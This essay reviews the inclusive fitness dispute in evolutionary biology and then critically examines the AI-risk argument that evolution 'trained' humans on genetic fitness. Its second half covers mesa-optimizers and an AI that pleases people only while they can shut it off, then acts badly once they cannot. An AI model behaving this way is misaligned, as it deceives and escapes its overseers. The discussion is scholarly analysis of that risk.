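Suppose that helping a sibling leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and the sibling with 10 more, but that two siblings who both try to help get in each other's way so badly that neither benefits. A rare gene for always helping disappears, because its carriers all lose 1 offspring and the only siblings who help them are fellow carriers, whose help is wasted. A gene for helping only a younger sibling spreads, because its carriers lose 1 when they are the older sibling and have an even chance of gaining 10 when they are the younger, for an average gain of 2.

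In a population where nobody helps, animals could therefore do much better, but a gene for always helping can't produce that improvement. Fromhage and Jennions know of no real cases like this. They discuss the possibility because several models in which individuals failed to maximize folk inclusive fitness, including Okasha and Martens's, rest on assumptions that allow it.

In the previous section's example with b = 2.5 and d = −0.4, all-or-nothing genes led to 25 per cent helping and flexible ones to 42 per cent. Only the second outcome is stable when mutations of every size can occur. At 25 per cent, helpers and non-helpers both gain 0.31 offspring compared with a population where nobody helps, but a mutant that helps half the time gains 0.36, so it spreads. At 42 per cent, the usual gain is 0.56, while a mutant that always helps gains 0.49 and one that never helps gains 0.52, so neither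 can spread.

Fromhage and Jennions also simulated 1,000 animals that interacted in pairs of siblings, with b = 5, c = 1 and d = −2.5. As the calculations predict, the population went to about 20 per cent helping while only all-or-nothing alleles were possible, and moved quickly to 40 per cent once flexible, intermediate alleles could arise. In other runs, the flexibility came from separate genes that sometimes reversed the main gene's effect. About five such genes for each behaviour were enough to reach 40 per cent.

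They conclude that a population is stable in the long run only if its members maximize folk inclusive fitness, because otherwise a rarely active gene that improved their behaviour would spread. Such genes need not be common, as long as they eventually arise. As in Grafen's version of the claim about design, the maximized quantity need not rise over time, and a population at one maximum can still move to another.

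This is a good reply to the models with all-or-nothing genes, but it doesn't favour the folk definition over its rivals. Levin and Grafen later got the same 42 per cent from inclusive fitness, also by letting animals mix behaviours.

### A breeder and a helper that need each other

Fromhage and Jennions agree that the two measures favour the same behaviour when effects are additive. They object to Hamilton's measure in cases where animals' contributions cannot be separated. In the University of Jyväskylä's *Organisms aim to maximise inclusive fitness* (2019), Jennions gives the example of a queen bee, whose behaviour and body make no sense without her workers' help.

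Fromhage and Jennions's main example is a species that can reproduce only in pairs of one breeder and one helper. Each pair has 2 offspring, both the breeder's. One animal chooses its role and the other has to take the remaining one. If the first animal breeds, it would have no offspring without the helper, so Fromhage and Jennions subtract both, as they think Hamilton's definition requires, which leaves an inclusive fitness of 0. If it helps, its inclusive fitness is its partner's 2 offspring weighted by relatedness, or 2r. Hamilton's measure then implies that animals should prefer to help, although a breeder passes on more of its genes unless the two are clones.

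Geoff Wild and Stuart West replied in November 2026 with *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. They argue that inclusive fitness excludes neighbours' effects on an animal only where those effects differ from the population average. These are excluded because an animal with an unusual gene tends to have relatives with the same gene, and the effects of the relatives' unusual behaviour are already credited to the relatives. Average effects are included because every animal experiences them.

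If first animals help with average probability z, they have 2(1 − z) offspring on average, which includes the benefit of a helper's normal work. If one of them becomes slightly more likely to help, it loses 2 offspring and its partner gains 2 per unit of extra helping. Its inclusive fitness therefore changes by −2 + 2r, where r is their relatedness. This is negative unless the animals are clones (r = 1), so the first animal should breed.

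For full siblings, in a population where the first animal normally breeds, the results are:

| Measure | If it breeds | If it helps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's, according to Fromhage and Jennions | 0 | 1 | help |
| Hamilton's, according to Wild and West | 2 | 1 | breed |
| Folk inclusive fitness | 2 | 1 | breed |

Both sides therefore expect the animal to breed, and they agree on how much it would lose by helping, but they disagree about what Hamilton's definition implies. David Queller had already reached the accepted answer in 1996 by applying Hamilton's rule separately to a gene for each role.

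### What Hamilton's definition removes

Hamilton's wording, which removes "all components" due to the social environment, favours Fromhage and Jennions. But researchers have long used inclusive fitness the way Wild and West describe. Models of sex ratios, for example, would be useless if they left out competition for mates.

Wild and West's own example is about young animals that either stay in the group where they were born or leave for another. A share z of them leave, and a share μ of those die on the way. The survivors compete with the animals that stayed for a fixed number of places. By leaving, an animal risks death but makes room for others. A share (1 − z)/(1 − μz) of the competitors in its group were born there, and these are its relatives, so selection favours more leaving when

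r(1 − z)/(1 − μz) > μ

The calculation has to include average competition, even though that is a social effect. It excludes only the extra room an animal gets because its relatives share its genes and so are also unusually likely to leave.

If half the young leave, 40 per cent of those die, and r is one half, then 62.5 per cent of the competitors were born in the group. Multiplying 0.625 by r gives a benefit of about 0.31, which is less than the 0.4 risk of death, so selection favours less leaving. Without correction, the folk measure counts the benefit twice, as 0.625, and wrongly implies that selection favours more leaving.

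Wild and West deny that they are repairing the theory after the fact. But they cite Levin and Grafen for the practice of removing only deviations, and Levin and Grafen called their own version "a reinterpretation of Hamilton's definition that makes it usable in this context". Biologists were therefore using a workable version before Wild and West wrote, but Fromhage and Jennions understandably took Hamilton's sentence literally.

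Two cases from a 2024 paper by Fromhage, Jennions, Myllymaa and Henshaw depend on the same question of interpretation. In one, a parent can save only one of two drowning children, and raised one of them with help from others. On the literal reading, the parent should save the child raised without help, because the helped child doesn't count. Wild and West answer that the past help is the same whatever the parent does now, so the two children count equally.

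The other case is about termite queens that can't reproduce without workers. If all of a queen's offspring are credited to the workers, her inclusive fitness is zero and selection should never favour becoming a queen. Wild and West imagine that a queen with f offspring swaps places with a worker. She would lose f and gain only rf through the worker's reproduction, so she is better off as queen. This answers the objection, but it doesn't explain why workers remain workers, since by the same calculation they would gain from the swap.

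### Does the folk measure add anything?

Wild and West also reject the idea that organisms are designed to maximize folk inclusive fitness. They argue that this measure double counts, that animals do not control it, and that correcting it leads back to inclusive fitness.

Fromhage and Jennions had argued that double counting becomes negligible if a gene is rarely active. Wild and West disagree, because the effects of relatives on an animal shrink no faster than its own effects on them. Wild and West are right about comparisons between carriers and non-carriers, while Fromhage and Jennions are right about comparisons between animals that help and animals that don't. Take b = 1.5 and c = 1 again, with a rare gene that makes one carrier in a hundred help a full sibling. Averaged over all carriers, the cost is 0.01, the help they receive is worth 0.0075 and the help they give is worth another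 0.0075. Their folk scores are therefore 0.005 above those of non-carriers, when they should be lower. Among carriers that help, only one in 200 has a sibling that also helps. Their scores are about 0.24 below those of animals that don't help, close to the correct 0.25. The folk measure can therefore compare behaviours if animals that behave differently have similar neighbours.

Wild and West object that an animal does not control everything in the folk measure, which includes offspring it has only because its relatives behaved unusually. Fromhage and Jennions had replied to an earlier version of this objection in 2019, in a list of forty questions and answers published with their paper. They said that an animal can influence an outcome without being its only cause, as when two animals must cooperate to produce offspring and each affects the result. Wild and West's measure also includes the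 average behaviour of others, which no individual controls. Under either measure, an animal that compares its options can treat the part it does not control as fixed.

The correction compares the animal with one prevented from acting. Wild and West show that in the example about leaving home, this correction turns the folk measure into the inclusive fitness effect, so they see no reason to add the extra benefits and then subtract them. They reach a similar conclusion about *Realistic genetic architecture enables organismal adaptation as predicted under the folk definition of inclusive fitness*, a 2021 paper by Garcia-Costoya and Fromhage. An inclusive fitness argument gives the same prediction there as the corrected folk measure, and both assume weak selection. Fromhage and Jennions themselves say that a standard way to build these models already finds the strategies that maximize folk inclusive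 fitness.

The two measures can still disagree about genes with large effects. The corrected folk measure judges an act among the neighbours the animal actually has, while Wild and West's judges it against the population average. A gene that makes all its carriers help gives them unusually helpful siblings, so the two settings differ. The table shows a rare gene of this kind among full siblings, with c = 1:

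| b and d | Fate of the gene | Effect of helping, corrected folk measure | Effect of helping, population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and −2 | spreads | −0.25 | +1.25 |
| 10 and −10 | disappears | −3.5 | +4 |

The folk measure predicts the wrong direction in the top row, and the population-average measure does so in the bottom row. Fromhage and Jennions acknowledge cases like the first but expect them to be temporary, because genes that sometimes prevent the helping will then spread. Both cases violate Wild and West's assumption of weak selection. Neither side has identified a behaviour that one measure predicts in the long run and the other, as its supporters use it, rules out.

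Wild and West also explain how to divide a bonus that two helpers produce together, which Allen and Nowak had said Hamilton's definition could not do. Under weak selection, they assign half to each helper. With benefit b = 1.5, cost c = 1 and bonus d = 0.4, and ignoring competition between neighbours, this lowers a helper's cost to 0.8 and raises its sibling's benefit to 1.7. Multiplied by the siblings' relatedness of one half, the benefit is 0.85, which exceeds the cost, so helping should be the more common behaviour in the long run. But the equal split does not show what selection favours at every frequency, since a gene for always helping still declines if only a fifth of the population helps.

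Queller, who had refereed the 2019 paper, published a commentary on it called *What life is for*. Wild and West cite the commentary when they call the proposal a "serious and unresolved challenge". They say textbooks would need rewriting if the proposal were correct. Smaller changes may be enough, because the predictions agree. Textbooks that use the folk definition could keep it if they explained that the measure is for comparing one animal's options, and those that use Hamilton's could explain what "social environment" leaves out.

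### The colony as the maximizing agent

Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, ask what a whole colony maximizes, which avoids dividing the credit between queens and workers. They extend Grafen's project of linking Price's equation to optimization. Each colony in their model has one queen and a fixed number of workers that never reproduce, so selection acts only between colonies. Each colony behaves as if to maximize its expected number of surviving offspring, with no weighting by relatedness.

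If the queen's genes alone determine what the colony does, the workers are in effect part of her body, and the result is the same as Grafen's for individuals. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson described workers this way in 2010, but Twyman and Gardner do not consider the description realistic.

The result also holds if the workers' genes have some or all of the control, but then relatedness matters. Suppose a gene makes workers build a better nest. Their colony produces more young, but the gene spreads only if the queen tends to carry it too. Selection can act on such genes whenever relatedness is above zero. This fits the evidence that eusociality arose in families with a single father and that queens in some species later evolved to mate with several males. The resulting drop in relatedness does not stop selection from improving the colony once workers can no longer reproduce.

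The theory covers few real insects, because a single queen has a complete monopoly on reproduction only in some stingless bees and ants. In many other species, workers lay male eggs or several queens share a nest. Selection then also acts within colonies, and all the links between selection and colony-level maximization fail. Twyman and Gardner also assume that a better kind of colony can enter the population fully formed, for example by migration. An earlier model by Gardner and Grafen introduced rare individuals instead, and in one version they might not end up together in a better group.

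### Many measures of fitness

Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, doubt that biologists need a single measure. They distinguish a model's inputs, such as birth and death rates, from the long-term results derived from them. Suppose a type of organism has 0.2 offspring a year and a yearly death rate of 0.1. On average, it has 2 offspring over its lifetime, and its lineage grows at a rate of 0.1 a year. A type with both rates doubled also has 2 offspring, but its lineage grows twice as fast, so selection favours it after a disaster kills much of the population.

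If all of a plant's seeds germinate every year, one drought can wipe out its lineage. In a simulation with a drought every 20 years on average, a newly arrived type had the highest average growth rate when about 80 per cent of its seeds germinated each year, but its chance of surviving for 20 generations was highest at a much lower percentage.

The 2024 paper by Fromhage and colleagues recommends folk inclusive fitness as the standard for judging whether a change is an improvement. Smith and colleagues reply that it concentrates on social behaviour and neglects complications such as overlapping generations. They prefer several principles of design to one and do not claim that selection maximizes any version of fitness.

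They think long-term success is easiest to understand as a property of a genetic lineage, which is all the copies of a gene that descend from one mutation. Inclusive fitness can also describe a lineage, as the average success of its members over everything that might happen to the lineage. Birch notes that some biologists already use the term for traits, strategies or lineages, whereas Hamilton used it for individuals. But a lineage does not choose whether to breed or help, so for questions about design, Smith and colleagues look at strategies, such as a plant's tendency to keep some of its seeds dormant, and ask which ones evolve under given conditions.

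## 2007 to 2026: Inclusive genetic fitness as the objective humans were "trained" on

Many people who write about the dangers of AI hold that evolution optimized humans for a quantity they call inclusive genetic fitness, or IGF, and they use this claim to predict how AI systems might go wrong. Smith and colleagues did not claim that selection maximizes any version of fitness.

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its behaviour scores better on some measure. This measure is called the objective, or the loss function if lower scores are better. In the argument from evolution, natural selection is a kind of training, with IGF as the objective and humans as the result. Humans use contraception and care about many things besides reproduction, so an AI might also end up caring about something other than its training objective.

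### Yudkowsky's essays of 2007

By 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, had made most of the biological half of the argument in two essays that draw no conclusions about AI. One of them, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to scarce food and now leads them to ice cream. People have this taste because their ancestors liked sugar, ate apples and reproduced, but a cookie tastes good whether or not eating it will lead to more children.

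That explanation requires only that people who liked sugar tended to leave more descendants, not that evolution has a single objective. But Yudkowsky also says that true maximizers would pursue "their alleles' inclusive genetic fitness", which is an odd phrase, because Hamilton defined inclusive fitness as a property of an individual.

*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) is much bolder. Yudkowsky calls evolution a "blind idiot god" with IGF as its "sole and absolute obsession", and describes human motives as "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire". (A utility function is a formula that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them.) He imagines creatures that care only about IGF. They would eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and would give up candy once it stopped helping. A woman past menopause would look after her grandchildren until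 she became a net burden, and then end her life. Hamilton had reasoned similarly about moths that have finished breeding.

Yudkowsky thinks such creatures are possible in principle, but that evolution had no easy way to produce them. Early brains could not work out that eating fruit in autumn stores fat for the winter, which allows mating in spring. Selection therefore made animals find immediate things rewarding, such as a sweet taste. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of the same rewards. That took a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around the concept of fitness.

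In the essay, Yudkowsky describes the "one pure utility function" in three ways but treats them as one quantity. He first writes that only the copies a gene produces count in evolution. He then explains relatedness correctly, as shared variation within a population. Later he writes that steel skin would be pointless if it lowered an organism's reproductive capacity by 1 per cent, which sounds like personal fitness.

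### Learned optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used evolution to illustrate a more general problem. They call something an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible models, and it may find a model that is itself an optimizer, such as one that searches through plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta", and the training process the base optimizer.

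Each has its own objective:

θ* = the θ that maximizes the expected value of O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the π that maximizes the expected value of O_mesa(π | θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and π is a way of behaving. The model behaves in whatever way scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. Training keeps the parameters whose behaviour scores best on the training objective, O_base. O_mesa affects the first line only through the model's behaviour, so any internal objective can survive as long as it produces the right behaviour during training.

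Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and an agent whose goal is to reach red things will score equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, only the first will go to the door.

In the biological version, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues write that evolution selects organisms for their IGF "to a first approximation". A paragraph later, they say that humans place little value on evolution's objective, at least in the sense of caring about "their alleles' frequency in the population". They don't comment on this shift from a property of organisms to a property of alleles. But they don't put much weight on the comparison. In a footnote they admit that the real situation is more complicated, and they offer evolution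 as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, which requires only one case in which selection produced a mind with goals of its own.

They also suggest why such goals might be better for reproduction than caring about reproduction itself. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Making pain unpleasant takes much less computation. Early humans also had no way to observe DNA, so a brain that valued genetic fitness would have needed an innate concept of it. These explanations work whether one calls what selection favours reproduction, gene copies or inclusive fitness.

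### From 2022 to the 2025 book

The argument took its most influential form in 2022. Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" presents humans as evidence that training fails to instil the intended goal even with "a very exact, very simple loss function". It dates the break between human behaviour and "inclusive reproductive fitness" to the recent burst of technology that included contraception, rather than to the start of farming. According to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, Nate Soares elaborated on a point from this essay in a 2022 post. Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "sharp left turn" for the problem that an AI might suddenly become competent in many new areas while its good behaviour fails to carry over to them. In a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he points out that apes ate because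 they were hungry and could not have reasoned about inclusive genetic fitness, and that their human descendants can reason about it but invented condoms anyway.

Some readers objected that people do care about their children. Soares replied later in 2022 with a thought experiment in which someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A true maximizer of IGF would consider this one of the best offers imaginable, but most people would be horrified. Soares hoped it was uncontroversial that humans do not literally maximize IGF. He treated as a separate claim that an AI that valued goodness only in the way humans value IGF would produce a bad future.

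Soares also considered the objection that evolution has no definite wishes, so we can't say whether it "wanted" people to have many descendants or many copies of their genomes. He agreed that the question makes no sense, because evolution can't want anything. This didn't reassure him, since an AI might equally decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count. The concession is a considerable retreat from "one pure utility function", although Soares presents it as a reason for more worry.

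Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, they note that sperm banks have to pay donors, that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and that births per woman have fallen in every region of the world since 1950. In the most industrialized regions, they fell from roughly three or four to two or fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a safe treatment that prevents illness and prolongs healthy life by replacing all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. They expect that most parents would be delighted for their children to have it, and conclude that people like having families but don't care about propagating DNA.

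By November 2026 the comparison had appeared in teaching material. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses humans as "a famous example" to introduce the gap between a model's objective and its training objective. It gives evolution's objective as "leaving more offspring" and lists pleasure, love and curiosity among the things humans pursue instead.

### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

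1. Natural selection shaped human minds by favouring whatever led to a certain result, usually called IGF.
2. Human minds came to pursue other things, such as sweet food, sex, status and the company of their children.
3. In ancestral conditions, pursuing these things tended to produce the favoured result. In modern conditions it often does not.
4. Developers also shape an AI by favouring behaviour that scores well on an objective, without directly choosing the goals inside the model.
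5. So an AI may come to pursue something other than its training objective, and this may show only when its circumstances change.

The first premise has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, selection merely favoured traits that led to some outcome, such as reproduction. In the stronger version, selection also had one exact, simple objective that stayed the same. The stronger version makes the human case look much worse for AI developers, because if a process with such a clear objective could not get humans to share it over millions of years, developers with vaguer objectives should expect to do no better.

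| Text | The favoured result | Version |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* | the IGF of a person's alleles | needs only the weaker |
| *Thou Art Godshatter* | gene copies, relatives' shared genes, reproductive capacity | states the stronger |
| Hubinger and colleagues | organisms' IGF, then allele frequency | needs only the weaker |
| Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" | "inclusive reproductive fitness" | states the stronger |
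| Soares in 2022 | IGF | uses the words of the stronger, but defends the weaker |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supplement | propagating genes or DNA | needs the stronger only for the DNA treatment |
| *Deep Learning for Physicists* | leaving more offspring | needs only the weaker |

The stronger version is familiar enough to have become a joke. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist Doomimir promises empirical evidence and begins by announcing that humans were optimized for "one thing only". His opponent, Simplicia, makes a face at the audience. By contrast, the LessWrong wiki's *Adaptation Executors* calls evolution "a historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce". On this description, evolution has no objective in any strict sense.

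### Is fitness the target or the measurement?

In 2023 Kaj Sotala disputed the first premise, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't itself what selection selects for.

A hypothetical breeder likes light-coloured moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of an allele for lightness, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, along with three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each moth that breeds contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the 120 copies of the light allele become 5,400, and the 80 copies of the dark allele become 2,600. The alleles' fitnesses, in new copies per original copy, are therefore 45 and 32.5. These fitnesses measure how much the breeder favoured lightness, but it would be strange to say the breeder was trying to produce moths with high fitness.

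Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. England's peppered moths were mostly light until soot blackened the trees around industrial cities. Dark moths then had better camouflage and became common, but light moths returned after the air improved. Some bacteria go through a similar cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and an antidote kills its competitors. Once only resistant bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that make only the antidote do better. When no bacteria make the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too, and once the antidote is gone, the toxin is useful again. Selection favours a trait at one point in the cycle and opposes it at another, whereas someone training an AI to classify pictures would keep rewarding correct answers.

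On this view, selection gave humans a mixture of desires, including a desire for children, and most people still act on them. Sotala suggests that if training an AI to care about people is like selecting humans to care about their children, the human case is weak evidence that the AI would keep caring about them.

One respondent to Sotala grants that "IGF is the objective" is loose shorthand, but denies that natural selection on moths resembles a breeder's selection in the way that matters. A breeder chooses a colour and that choice determines fitness, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and that colour becomes common. The respondent compares this to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Early in training, a tactic may win because the opponents are weak. Once they learn to counter it, training stops rewarding it,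 but the objective is still to win, as it was from the start.

Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a player whom the trainer rewards for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. At every stage of the circle, though, bacteria with the favoured trait leave more copies of it than their rivals do, which seems to make the analogy wrong. But this is true of every case of selection, whatever the trait, partly because, like the regression form of Hamilton's rule, it specifies so little. The respondent has shown that something stays the same from one environment to the next, but not that it is a quantity an individual could pursue.

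### Old drives and new actions

The respondent's argument about AI rests on drives that are abstract enough to leave the choice of action to reasoning, and it does not require such a quantity. The drive to breathe leaves little such choice, because it is almost the same thing as the act. A desire for knowledge, by contrast, may once have led people to taste unfamiliar plants, and it now leads them to write mathematics or launch rockets, neither of which selection ever favoured.

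The eradication of smallpox is an example. For most of history nobody could have attempted it, so an observer would have seen no sign of a drive to eradicate diseases. Then people learned how diseases spread and soon organized vaccination across the world, out of the curiosity, altruism and fear of death they had always had. The respondent worries that an AI could change its behaviour just as abruptly. It might please people while they can switch it off, because pleasing them serves some odd drive that training happened to produce. If people lost that ability, the same drive could lead it to do something terrible.

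This argument works even if selection had many objectives, or objectives that kept changing. Sotala accepts that a trained goal can have different effects in new circumstances, but thinks many writers want a stronger conclusion, that an AI will by default stray catastrophically far from what its developers intended. Sotala argues that evolution supports this conclusion only if it had a single coherent objective. Otherwise, modern human behaviour might show only that humans never had one objective to stray from. The respondent replies that the modest argument is already worrying. Sotala agrees that old drives can produce behaviour unlike anything in the ancestral environment, but does not see this as a break with ancestral values, since ancient people would have understood why anyone would want to end a disease.

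Sotala is right that nobody can measure how far humans have strayed without specifying what they have strayed from. The respondent avoids this problem by claiming only that actions can change a great deal while drives stay the same. But that claim about humans cannot establish how badly an AI would behave, so the evidence for a catastrophe has to come from elsewhere.

Another commenter supported the point about distance with the example of sperm donors. A few men have fathered hundreds of children this way with little effort, yet nearly all other men ignore the opportunity. Sotala replied that there were no sperm banks in ancestral times, so selection could not have favoured using them. That is a good explanation of why most men don't donate, but it is also what the weaker version of the argument predicts, since the desires selection produced need not respond to a new way of reproducing.

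### Counting humans as a success

Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the same history in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, where he argues that humans are evolution's great success. If the objective is something like the number of copies of human genes, and a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He also doubts that birth control is a recent accident, noting that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of contraceptive herbs.

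Cannell puts the argument more formally in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with a critic. Human brains have largely shaped today's world in pursuit of their own goals, which only approximate fitness. Yet that world scores extremely well on fitness, so any gap between those goals and fitness has done little harm so far.

The critic prefers a different measure, the relative frequency of a person's genes in the next generation, given the opportunities that person had. The two measures can disagree. Suppose a population grows from 1,000 to 2,000 people while the carriers of some allele increase from 100 to 150. The number of carriers has risen by 50 per cent, but their share of the population has fallen from 10 to 7.5 per cent. The allele has done well by Cannell's measure but badly by the critic's.

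Population genetics supports the critic, because natural selection is a change in the relative frequencies of gene variants. Selection can reduce the size of a population, as in the earlier example in which selfish organisms replaced altruists and average fitness fell. If evolution's objective were the number of gene copies in the species, it would have failed in that example. Humans have become numerous, but that isn't good evidence that they are well adapted to what selection favoured in them.

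Cannell replies that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so individual failures are normal and only the success of the population as a whole matters. The critic answers that the relevant question is whether people could have reproduced more if they had tried, and that many obviously could have. The critic also thinks technology made humans numerous mainly because power is useful for almost any goal, so what people do with that power is a better guide to what they want.

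Cannell's optimism depends partly on there being many AIs, so that their individual faults average out. He accepts that the comparison with a whole species would not hold if a single AI suddenly took over the world.

By the end, the critic had given up the stronger version of the first premise, though not for Cannell's reasons. Because evolution doesn't plan, the critic no longer thought it sensible to say that evolution has a utility function for humans to be misaligned with. The critic still held that a process had designed an optimizer by "selecting really hard for X" and that the optimizer "ended up trying to do Y", and regards that as enough for the comparison with AI.

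### Individuals, alleles and DNA

A commenter on the dialogue complained that "IGF" conflates two concepts from biology, the inclusive fitness of individuals and the frequency of alleles. Cannell answered that he had meant something like the fitness of the genotype an individual shares with others, which is a third concept. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's "alleles' inclusive genetic fitness" and to the unannounced switch in the 2019 paper. But the commenter was wrong to describe inclusive fitness as a relic from before biologists knew about genes, since Hamilton derived it in 1964 from a model of how an allele spreads.

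*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from around the beginning of 2026, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of confusing two meanings of "gene": the molecular gene, which is a stretch of DNA, and the Mendelian gene, which is a unit of heredity, whatever it consists of. If selection favoured making as many DNA molecules as possible, animals should fill their cells with spare copies of the genome, which would take almost no resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. Selection favours passing on traits, so the post calls it confusing that the book's supplement accepts that people may care about passing on traits but denies that they care about genes.

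This is a good objection to the thought experiment, because Hamilton's and Price's mathematics doesn't depend on what genes are made of. If the new machinery carried the same inherited differences from parents to children, a population geneticist could still track their frequencies. If it didn't, parents who chose the treatment would be giving up some evolutionary fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify whether the machinery would carry these differences, but their points about sperm banks and birth rates don't depend on it.

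A commenter on Cannell's essay had already pointed out that the history of life so far is consistent with more than one account of what evolution rewards. It could be copies of DNA molecules, DNA and accurate computer simulations of it, or anything that works like DNA. If people one day moved into computers, that would be a disaster by the first standard and might be a triumph by the others. The maze with red doors poses the same kind of problem, except that with evolution, the training objective is what can't be identified from the evidence.

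*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that most humans are fairly well aligned with evolution, because they want there to be future people who resemble them. This argument is less convincing, since a wish for humanity to continue mostly concerns traits that all humans share, and genes that everybody has don't affect which alleles spread.

One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* defends the comparison by giving up more of the stronger version. The commenter argues that it doesn't matter that evolution has no goals, because gradient descent, the usual procedure for training AI models, has none either and just makes one small adjustment after another. The post itself accepts the weakest conclusion, which it attributes to the 2019 paper, that selecting for a criterion can produce something with other goals.

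None of these contributions from 2025 and 2026 addresses the biologists' dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether people care about their genes, but not how to count help given to relatives, which is the problem inclusive fitness was introduced to solve. The post about Mendelian genes corrects them on what a gene is, but mentions neither Hamilton nor the controversy that began in 2010. *Deep Learning for Physicists* uses number of offspring, the measure Hamilton found inadequate for social behaviour.

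## Whether the argument about AI depends on which definition is right

The argument from evolution compares how developers shape AI systems with how natural selection shaped human minds. The definition of fitness doesn't affect the part about developers, but it might affect the part about humans, because a person can do badly by one definition and well by another.

### One family on four measures

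Suppose a woman can have two children, have none but enable her full sister to have two more, or have none and help nobody. A second woman has two children without unusual help. A third also has two, but only because her parents do far more childcare than most grandparents.

| | Personal fitness | Hamilton's inclusive fitness | Folk inclusive fitness | Expected copies of a rare allele she carries |
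|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two children | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| No children, two more for her sister | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| No children, no help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three children, one owed to grandparents | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1½ |

In the last column, each of her own children has an even chance of inheriting the allele. Her sister has an even chance of carrying it and, if she does, passes it to each of her children half the time.

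All four measures favour having two children over the first woman's other options. They differ about the childless aunt, whose help to her sister counts in every measure except personal fitness. Even on the other three, helping would be her best option only if it gave her sister more than four extra children.

Hamilton's measure and the folk one differ in how they count the grandparents' help. On Hamilton's measure, the third child counts toward the grandparents' score, not the second woman's, so she scores the same as a woman with two children. The two measures can even rank two women in opposite orders. If a woman with two children also enabled her sister to have one more, she would score 2.5 on both measures, which is higher than the second woman's score on Hamilton's measure but lower than the second woman's score on the folk one.

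These scores subtract only the effects of unusual neighbours, following the reading of Hamilton that Wild and West defend in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. They compare average social effects to rain, which falls on everyone. So if all grandparents did this much childcare, the third child would count. On the literal reading, which also subtracts ordinary help, most parents would score close to zero, because hardly anyone raises a child without help from relatives, neighbours or midwives.

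But although the two measures disagree about which woman has done better, they agree about what each should do. Once the grandparents have offered their help, a third child adds one to the mother's folk score. By the reasoning Wild and West apply to the two drowning children, it should also add one to her inclusive fitness, because the offer doesn't depend on her decision. The argument about AI concerns whether people's choices serve the result that selection favoured, so this disagreement makes little difference to it.

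Because allele frequency is a share, whether having two children counts as a success or a failure also depends on how many children other people choose to have. If carriers of a rare allele have two children each while other couples average three, the allele's share falls by a third. If the other couples average 1.5, it rises by a third.

### Falling birth rates

Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?* puts the world average at almost 5 children per woman in 1950 and 2.2 now. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself if few children die. PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that two thirds of the world's people live in countries below that level. The rate was 1.34 in the European Union in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). To Vima puts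 the 2025 rate at 1.57 in the United States, and The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) puts it at 0.8 in South Korea, up slightly from 2024. Somalia and Chad have the highest rates, at 5.9.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think global fertility is probably already below replacement. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.2 because more children die in poor countries, as bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* explains. The United Nations does not expect global fertility to fall below replacement for another two decades.

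These rates measure births in a single year, so they fall temporarily when women postpone having children. In the United States, births are falling among women in their twenties but rising among those over 30, according to NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026). Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, avoid this problem by counting the children women have over their whole lives. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. More women have no children, and mothers have smaller families. In 2023, Sotala gave falling birth rates little weight as evidence that humans had strayed from their old drives. One reason was that nobody knew how long the fall would last, and the lifetime figures weaken that reason.

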